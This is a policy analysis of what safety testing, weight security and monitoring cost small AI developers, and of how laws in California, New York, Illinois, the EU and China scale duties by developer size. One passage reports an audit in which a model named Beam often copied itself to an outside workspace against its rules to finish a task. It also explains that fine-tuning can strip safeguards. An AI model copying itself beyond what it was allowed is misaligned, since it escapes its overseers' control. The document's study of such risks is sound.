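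Reflection AI's trial had 20 participants, too few to support its conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it can't measure how much either model adds to an internet search. It offers weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than a model anyone could already download, the comparison that mattered most for the decision to release Beam.

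### Experts in biology and hidden aims

Even this small trial needed two outside influenza experts to help write the marking scheme. The team left out several key steps so that the scheme wouldn't help an attacker. Red teaming in biology is expensive because it also needs specialists. A general tester can see that a model has answered a dangerous question, but only someone with the right laboratory background can tell whether the answer would work. Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons may also require people with government security clearance, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

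Reflection AI bought 1,500 hours of red teaming from two outside companies, Handshake and Mercor, to cover 13 kinds of harm, from biological weapons to copyright. That is about 115 hours for each kind if the testers divided their time evenly. At the illustrative rate of $100 an hour used earlier for Anthropic's red teamers, the contract would cost $150,000, or 7.5% of a $2 million budget. Specialists in dangerous viruses would probably charge more. A small developer can buy fewer hours of testing, even though its model will have at least as many weaknesses to find.

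A model may also have aims that its developer didn't intend and can't easily see. Software now does part of the search for them. Reflection AI used a program called Inspect Petri, in which one model invents situations for another and grades the other's behavior. The company ran 16 scenarios 20 times each. In every scenario, Beam had an ordinary job and an opportunity to weaken some control over itself, such as a log of its actions or a scheduled shutdown.

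Beam never resisted shutdown or weakened oversight in these tests. But in one scenario it often started copying itself to an outside workspace so the copy could finish a job, usually after noting that this was not allowed. Reflection AI rated the risk of losing control of Beam as limited, partly because the copying seemed aimed at completing the task rather than at self-preservation. A team without specialists would struggle to make or defend that judgement. Good scores can be just as hard to interpret, since several other models scored zero in the same scenario only because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

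### Keeping thieves away from the weights

The developer of a closed model must also protect its weights from theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security. According to *Security*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, the first level stops amateurs, the third is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth is for a developer that a foreign government has made a priority target. The speaker guessed informally in May 2025 that most frontier labs were somewhere between the second and third levels, though the labs may have improved since.

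Costs rise steeply towards the highest security levels. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which adapts the scheme to a lab's research secrets, explains that the lower levels largely extend controls that companies already use. The higher ones need isolated systems and buildings, and stricter staff checks. For the fifth level, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with strictly separated parts and one-way data links. Designs for this level also limit how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, so an intruder can't quickly copy a very large file.

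*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the opponents at SL5 as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. They would be just as skilled when attacking a small company. A small developer could build a smaller facility, but it would still have to guard the doors, vet the staff and inspect the equipment.

### Watching accounts at night

A developer that runs its own service needs someone to respond when software flags a dangerous account, which can happen at any hour. A week has 168 hours, and an employee works about 35 of them after allowing for holidays and illness, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees. That is a tenth of the staff at a company of 50 people and about 0.1% at Anthropic. If each of the five costs $100,000 a year, the company spends $500,000 a year on this coverage, however few users it has.

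It is cheaper to keep employees on call, with an automatic alert to wake them. Reflection AI did this for technical faults while it trained Beam, with two people on call at any time. Software can also suspend a suspicious account until someone reviews it in the morning. This works reasonably well for suspected hacking, but it is much less suitable for a companion chatbot, where a user who talks about suicide may need help within minutes.

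### Testing an open-weight model at its worst

A developer that only publishes its weights can skip most of this security and monitoring, but it then depends on safeguards inside the model, and nobody yet knows how to make those last. Researchers who propose defences against harmful fine-tuning often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues report that even the best defences of these kinds fail much sooner when other researchers attack them. The more durable methods also tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

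Some methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Tse and colleagues report that attackers have defeated the leading ones by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Frontier labs can't reliably solve this problem by spending more, so a small developer loses little by leaving the research to others.

A developer can measure how dangerous its model would be without safeguards. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b before its release in 2025. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with practice puzzles.

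Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. On most of those tests, it matched or slightly beat the best open-weight models of the time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "High" threshold in either field. The researchers did not give rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get.

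OpenAI used the training system behind its reasoning models, biology data it developed with specialists, and outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. A small developer couldn't repeat this work, and few large ones seem to have tried.

### What a small developer can leave out

Many small developers don't need these safeguards, because their models are too weak or too limited in use to create the danger in question.

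| Safeguard | Usually unnecessary if… | Worth paying for if… |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial or expert red teaming in biology | older downloadable models do as well on biology tests | the model is a clear advance, or learned from specialised biological data |
| High-level weight security | the weights are public or the model is weak | the model is closed and close to the frontier |
| Staff watching accounts at all hours | the developer has no service of its own, or only a few business customers it knows | anyone can sign up, and misuse or a crisis could cause harm within hours |
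| Specialist audit of hidden aims | the model only answers questions | the model works as an agent with access to important systems |

Biology test scores can mislead unless they are compared with those of older models. On SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Reflection AI found that all 13 open-weight models it tried scored between 48% and 61%. A score of 31% is better than the median expert's. A new model that scored 50% would add little to the knowledge already available, although its score would look alarming by itself. Tse and colleagues accept simplified testing for models well below the frontier, but warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even when each developer is right that its own model changes little.

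A specialised model's general ability is a poor guide to which safety checks it needs. A university's model of proteins or DNA may be useless as a chatbot and still need review by a biosecurity expert. A hospital's retrained chatbot probably doesn't need that review, but someone should check whether it gives safe advice to a patient in distress.

A developer that plans to publish its weights still needs to protect them until release. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 would have been pointless if someone had stolen the model on the first day. Ordinary security is worth having anyway because it protects customers' data, as DeepSeek's exposed database showed.

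### When the original maker's tests still apply

A small developer that builds on another company's model can reasonably rely on that company's tests if the model is unchanged, the company has published results for the relevant danger, and the developer uses the model in much the same way and with the same filters. For example, a company that sells law firms a search page built on an unmodified model has little reason to pay for its own biology trial.

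Further training most clearly undermines this reliance, because the original refusal scores may no longer hold. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a developer materially changes the training data, training method, model design, tools or release method. Tools matter because a model that was safe as a chatbot may be able to do real damage once it can run commands or send emails. Test results for a hosted service also don't apply to a downloaded copy that lacks the service's filters.

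OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss already accounted for an opponent who retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible. The results can therefore still help a small developer estimate how much biology knowledge its own retrained version could have, unless it adds better data or methods than OpenAI used. OpenAI's refusal scores are much less useful for judging a retrained model. After retraining, the developer should repeat the cheap refusal tests first and pay for expert help only if the new training involves a dangerous field.

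The original model's maker may also not have tested for the risks of the product built on it. Character.AI, for example, turned open-weight general models into companions for lonely people, and a biology test can't show whether long emotional conversations will harm those users.

### Sharing the cost

Most of the cost of a laboratory trial is fixed, so trials are well suited to sharing among developers. If one developer with a $500 million budget and ten with $2 million budgets split the cost of a $1.9 million trial in proportion to their budgets, each small developer would pay about $7,300.

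The Active Site trial already had shared funding. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum, an industry body, paid for it with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. Anyone can read the results, but few companies can join the Forum. When its founders announced it in 2023, they opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models. A Forum report on safety frameworks named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Small developers may benefit indirectly from what these members publish, but they don't take part in the members' voluntary exchange of information about risks.

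Sharing a trial also makes its results less specific: participants in the Active Site trial could switch between models from three companies, so the result doesn't apply to any one of them. METR's post suggests that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. But to judge a small developer's model separately, researchers would need another group of participants, about 75 people under Hong and colleagues' original plan. A shared trial is more useful for checking whether cheap tests predict what people can do in a laboratory. If they do, small developers could use them with more confidence.

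Specialist evaluators are easier to share, and they already work with developers outside the frontier labs. Reflection AI used biology tests from SecureBio, four of which OpenAI had also used for gpt-oss. It got hacking challenges from Irregular and automated attacks from Gray Swan. These organisations can spread the cost of writing a test over many customers, but each developer still has to pay to run the tests and have someone interpret the results.

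Publicly funded testers could help developers who can't pay, but they currently choose to test the most capable models, and new capacity will take time to build. METR's post suggests that government AI safety institutes could run uplift trials too. They would compete for the same few people who know how to run them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* and describe early work on standard task libraries and reusable testing systems, which would save each new team from starting again.

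Account monitoring is harder to share because the evidence is in each developer's private records. A small developer can get some of the benefit by offering its model through a large cloud company that has its own security staff. The developer then depends on how carefully that company watches customers using someone else's model.

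## How do laws set lighter duties for smaller developers?

Some laws now require safeguards of this kind, mostly from the richest developers. Lawmakers usually use training compute, revenue or both to decide which developers a law covers. Other laws regulate a type of product, so a two-person company that sells it has the same duties as Google.

The compute thresholds are easier to picture as prices. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $28 million at the $4 per chip-hour used earlier. A run of 10²⁶ would cost about $280 million at the same rate.

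### California's two lines

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small frontier developer owned by a giant company therefore counts as large.

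| Duty or penalty for developers above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
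| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns | No | Yes |
| Pay a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic facts are the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A developer can put all of this in a model card, so a company that already writes even a short card has little more to do. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in its analysis of the bill, calls this disclosure a "high-level transparency report". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the developer must post it publicly, whereas comparable disclosures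 in the European Union go to regulators.

SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents but sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. The law's rules on retaliation are easier to enforce, because staff can sue a frontier developer of any size and a court can make the company pay their legal fees.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. To qualify, an incident must involve death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk", or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal probably wouldn't have qualified. Even if it had, the law would have required OpenAI to report it to California's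 Office of Emergency Services, not to warn the Australian agency.

Some of the most capable challengers currently fall below SB 53's revenue threshold. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, so in 2026 it has no duty under the law to publish a safety framework, even though its GLM-5.3 model comes close to Claude Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had reached only $300 million by June 2026, which suggests its 2025 revenue was also below the threshold. If either company trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have the law's four basic duties, though California might struggle to enforce them against a company in Beijing.

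Most companies that retrain other people's models also fall outside the law. Fine-tuning counts toward the compute threshold, but a company becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself. A hospital that spends a few thousand dollars adapting a huge open-weight model does not take on the original developer's duties.

California's legislators deliberately set lighter duties for smaller developers. In the law's opening findings, they mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledge that such companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify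 this.

### New York and Illinois

When New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025, the act's definitions, duties and penalties were rather different from those in California's law. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, calls the remaining differences minor but meaningful. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline is harder to meet for a company with 40 employees than for one with 5,000, because it has fewer people to investigate.

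Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law uses the same compute threshold, and Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says it isn't meant for the tools most businesses build or customise.

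| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute line | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |

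The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state requires audits only of large developers, which spares smaller ones a cost that would burden them much as the fixed costs of testing do. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

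The three laws are similar enough that a developer can mostly prepare for all of them at once. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* takes these bills as a sign of consensus about publishing safety frameworks.

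### The European Union's lower line

The EU's AI Act applies to much smaller developers. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based and whatever it earns. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. At the prices above, that much computing costs about $280,000. AI21 Labs' 2024 figure of 6 × 10²³ was six times the threshold.

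The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a paper on regulating AI through computing power, lists this threshold as still in force in September 2026.

| Duty | Ordinary model, below 10²⁵ | Open-source model, below 10²⁵ | Any model above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
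| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Secure the model and the hardware it runs on | No | No | Yes |

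A developer above the 10²⁵ threshold can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can put a model below the threshold in the group with heavier duties because of the model's abilities or reach. A small developer with an unusually capable model therefore can't rely on low compute alone to avoid those duties, whereas in California it can.

The open-source exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the architecture. Under the Commission's guidelines, a ban on commercial use, like the one in Cohere's licence, disqualifies a model, and so does a limit on how many users a company may have. Developers who want to control misuse through the licence therefore risk losing the exemption, although the guidelines leave room for narrow restrictions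 aimed at serious dangers. The exemption does not apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider under the Act only if the change is substantial. The guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that is 10²⁵ operations, or about $28 million of computing. Few small developers spend close to that on fine-tuning, and those that do have to document only their changes. But cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so the companies most likely to weaken a model's safety training will usually have no duties under this part of the law.

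Small firms get help meeting the EU AI Act's requirements but are not exempt from them. Under the EU code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, requirements should take account of a provider's size. Small firms with a systemic-risk model can ask the EU's AI Office for support with outside evaluations, but they still have to carry out or arrange the evaluations.

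The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, gave small model developers limited relief and left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. It extended several concessions for small and medium-sized firms, which have fewer than 250 employees, to companies with up to about 750. These concessions mostly concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

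### Rules that apply at any size

The Omnibus also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Because even weak image models can make such images, a compute threshold would have exempted many of the apps the ban is meant to stop.

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026 to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in the state. The operator must make clear that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referrals to crisis services. When the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by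 a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Companies like Character.AI and Luka must meet all these requirements, though both would fall far below California's threshold for frontier developers.

Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI for public use to post a summary of their training data. It covers companies that substantially modify a model, including by fine-tuning it, and has no minimum revenue threshold. California's AI Transparency Act sets rules for labelling and detecting AI-made images, video and audio, and applies to systems with more than a million monthly users. Midjourney is likely to exceed that number despite its small staff.

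China also regulates by type of service. Under rules from 2023, a company offering generative AI to the mainland public must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots. Under a national standard, developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check that their model refuses at least 95% of those it should refuse. The rules apply to startups but exempt companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public, so a research group can publish papers without filing anything.

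### Proposals in Washington

No federal law sets comparable duties, but Congress had three serious proposals before it by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

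| Proposal | Who would test models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set binding safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |

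Of the three, FRONTIER has addressed developer size in the most detail. The original version, introduced in July, set tiers of duties by developer size, from model cards to independent audits. One of its sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

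The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act say it would set requirements for frontier labs and minimum standards that states can add to (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They were still asking for comments on the text, so the definition of a frontier lab could change. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and a near-frontier developer could release several more models in that time.

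The executive branch is moving faster. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles releases.

On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, a tenth of California's threshold. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

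A run of that size costs $28 million, more than most startups can afford today. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost $7 million in four years, and many more startups could afford it. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more developers as prices fall, unless lawmakers raise it. California's annual review could address this if the legislature acts on the advice.

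Safety advocates complained instead that the draft was too weak. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, and that the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. One objection in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) is that the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

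Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, because he objects to who the bill covers, while they object to its requirements. A small developer might have to pay for an audit that gives the public very little information. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state laws and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other complaints.

### What a 40-person company owes

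Suppose a company with 40 employees and $20 million in revenue sells online access to a closed general-purpose model that it trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The final training run alone would have cost about $83 million at the price above, so investors must have paid for most of it.

| Place | What the company owes for the model |
|---|---|
| California | Nothing under SB 53; a public summary of its training data under AB 2013 |
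| New York and Illinois | Nothing under the frontier laws |
| European Union | All eight duties in the EU table, plus notice to the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ |
| China | A security assessment and a filing, if it offers a chatbot to the public there |

The company could avoid the EU duties by keeping its model off the European market. If it sells there, it must run evaluations, simulate attacks and secure its weights, much as OpenAI must. It could ask for help under the code of practice. It could also argue that its model is too far behind the frontier to pose a systemic risk.

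The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the rules on general-purpose models. Three per cent of its revenue is only $600,000, so the limit is €15 million, which is most of a year's revenue. The Commission must keep a fine proportionate, and would be unlikely to go so high for a first mistake. Oddly, the Act sets a lower limit for small firms that engage in a banned practice. They can be fined up to the lower of 7% of revenue and €35 million, or $1.4 million for this company.

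Changing one fact at a time gives quite different results:

- If the company publishes the weights under a fully open licence, it still owes all eight EU duties, because its model is above 10²⁵.
- If it had used 5 × 10²⁴ operations instead, it would owe the EU four duties for a closed model or two for an open-source one.
- If it had used more than 10²⁶ operations, it would owe California the four basic duties but face no civil penalty under SB 53. New York and Illinois would ask for much the same from January 2027.
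- If it turns the model into a companion chatbot, California's SB 243 applies in full.
- If it fine-tunes another company's model for $50,000, it owes California a summary of the data it used, and the EU nothing as a model provider.

A company can also stay below a compute threshold without building a weaker product. Ansari describes several ways, such as reusing parts of existing models or letting a model use far more computing on each answer. An ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that generates many answers and picks the best. None of the compute thresholds he compares includes the computing a model uses after training.

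### Few records of compliance

Very little is known about whether smaller covered developers comply with these laws. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish reports on safety incidents starting in January 2027, but they will combine the incidents and omit company names. Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalties under SB 53, so there will be no penalty cases to provide evidence of their compliance either.

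Outsiders can't tell which small developers SB 53 covers, because companies rarely disclose their training compute and the law doesn't require them to. A company that has posted no transparency report may be breaking the law, or it may have trained a model below the law's compute threshold. In the EU, developers must at least tell the Commission when a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

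*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should implement SB 53. The state still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports, according to the report. It argues that California must do more to ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and must strengthen the supply of people who can check companies' claims. Its summary gives no compliance rates for developers of any size.

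The best available sign that small developers are complying with Europe's rules is that a few, such as Writer, have signed the code of practice. Signing shows that a company has read the rules and is prepared to be judged by them. The Commission has been able to inspect models and fine their providers only since 2 August 2026, and much of what providers must document goes to regulators or customers rather than the public. The main exception is the summary of training data. Anyone can check whether a small developer has posted one, so it is a good starting point for researchers who want to measure compliance.

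## When does the case for lighter duties hold, and when does it fail?

These laws are too new to judge by their results, so the case for lighter duties still rests mainly on argument. It starts from the principle of proportionality. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a developer's obligations should match the risk it creates and leave it enough resources to comply and keep innovating. California's governor requested their report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the United States and 29 other governments had already agreed to consider a proportionate approach.

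Proportionality favours small developers only if four claims are true:

1. Smaller developers create less risk.
2. The same duty costs them proportionally more.
3. Heavy duties would protect the biggest companies from competition.
4. Exempting small developers doesn't move the risk to them.

High testing costs alone don't justify exempting a small developer whose model is as dangerous as a large developer's. They are a reason to help the small developer pay for the tests. American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million regardless of the manufacturer's size, because lead in a small manufacturer's products is just as poisonous.

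### Do smaller developers create less risk?

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer a simple way to think about the risk of misuse. They multiply the number of attempts a year (N) by the chance that each succeeds (P) and the harm from a success (h). They then multiply by an exposure factor (s), which is 1 for a public online service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights:

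expected harm = N × P × h × s

A small developer usually has fewer users, which lowers N, and a weaker model, which lowers P. The figures below are invented. In them, s is 1 and P is the chance of success that the model adds.

| Model | Attempts a year | Added chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular frontier chatbot | 10,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $10 million |
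| Small developer's chatbot | 100 | 0.1% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Specialised biological model | 0.01 | 1% | $1 trillion | $100 million |

The small chatbot creates a thousandth of the frontier chatbot's expected harm because it has fewer users and less ability, and these two reductions multiply. Its added risk is lower still if people can already download something similar. Someone who wants help writing malware gains little from a tenth model of the same ability.

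That reasoning works for deliberate misuse but not for accidents. A 2025 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, points out that harms such as bad health advice or help with a suicide attempt grow with the number of people exposed. Another careless companion app therefore adds to the harm even when similar apps already exist, because it reaches people they did not.

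The biological model in the table has almost no users who would misuse it, but a single successful misuse could be catastrophic. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most of them from universities. Even the largest specialised biological models took only about a hundredth of the computing of a frontier training run. In the survey, 95% of frontier language models had documented safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 1.4% of the specialised biological models. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment.

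These figures may be slightly too low, because a language model extracted most of the details from published papers and could have missed some safeguards. Many of the models may also need no safeguards; a program that predicts how tightly a drug molecule binds to a protein, for example, is unlikely to be used as a weapon. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological tools. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools had high potential for misuse and was fully open source.

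A chatbot can refuse to help design a dangerous virus, but a genome model only continues or scores a DNA sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that such models cannot recognize a user's intent, so safety depends mostly on outside controls, such as who gets access and what data the developer trains on. The expertise needed to use these models has also provided some protection, but Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general AI agents may erode it, since they can already do some of the work of choosing and operating the tools. Someone would still have to make the organism in a laboratory, and the Active Site trial found that the chatbots of 2025 gave novices no clear benefit there. The danger from a typical academic model is therefore uncertain, but the size of the group that built it is a poor guide to that danger.

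Companion apps are a more familiar exception. Character.AI's chatbots needed no advanced abilities to affect a distressed teenager.

Near-frontier open weights are the other clear exception, because P is high and the developer's lack of control over copies may push s above 1. Tse and colleagues observe that a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Holding back the weights for a month therefore loses the developer some time but leaves it able to choose either option.

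Smaller developers create less risk when their models are weaker than free alternatives, are used for ordinary work, and reach few vulnerable people. That probably describes most smaller developers, but headcount or revenue can't show which ones.

### What would compliance cost?

Fixed costs such as tests and policies burden small developers most, but the published estimates of compliance costs are all forecasts. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft that was stricter than the final law. Rinehart, who writes for the think tank AEI, collected official estimates for two American rules in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). Rinehart also asked several language models to estimate the cost of two state bills, and reported the results in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* and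 *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill*.

| Rule | Who made the estimate | Cost to one company |
|---|---|---|
| Draft EU AI Act, model trained with 10²⁴ operations | The Future Society | €820,000, or 1.34% of investment in the model |
| Draft EU AI Act, model trained with 10²⁶ operations | The Future Society | €1.4 million, or 0.07% |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first proposed | Language models, for Rinehart | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year |
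| Proposed federal reporting rule for advanced AI | US Commerce Department | 333 hours a year, if 15 companies share the total |
| California's privacy risk assessments | Economists working for the state | 120 hours in the first year |
| California's AB 1018, on automated decisions | Language models, for Rinehart | $2–6 million over ten years |

The EU figures support the claim about proportional cost. The larger model requires 33 times the investment of the smaller one, but its compliance cost is less than double. Documentation and quality management, for example, cost €360,000 at any size.

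The 1.34% is probably too low for a small company. The Future Society assumed that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, a figure it derived from OpenAI's accounts. A startup that rented its chips and spent €5 million in all would spend about 16% of it on the same compliance work. The estimate also leaves out the red teaming that large companies already do, which a startup might have to begin from nothing. However, the estimate is raised by its use of San Francisco salaries, which are two to three times European ones, and by its assumption that the model fails its first outside evaluation and needs a second. The Future Society used its results to argue for stricter rules.

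Small firms may also pay more per hour. California's economists assumed that a company's own staff would do the privacy assessment at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 in all. Rinehart notes that many small businesses would have to hire a consultant, and the same work costs $17,760 at $148 an hour.

None of these numbers is very reliable. Business groups told the Commerce Department that its estimate was far too low. Rinehart's estimates, made with language models, ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year of complying with the same rule. Rinehart also cites a 2018 federal watchdog review that found one official estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

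Data on what American firms spend on compliance complicate the claim. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang measured the share of each firm's wages spent on compliance tasks. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it was about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* (2024), 18% higher than at large firms. The researchers point to fixed costs, rules that get stricter with size, and uneven enforcement. The smallest firms may therefore spend a smaller share because lawmakers already exempt them from many rules.

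If AI follows the same pattern, the burden will be heaviest for companies like Moonshot, with about 300 people, rather than the smallest startups. But the study covers firms in general, and an AI developer like Anthropic spends far more on computing than on staff. Even a cost equal to a large share of its wages would be a modest share of its total costs.

### Would heavy duties protect the biggest companies?

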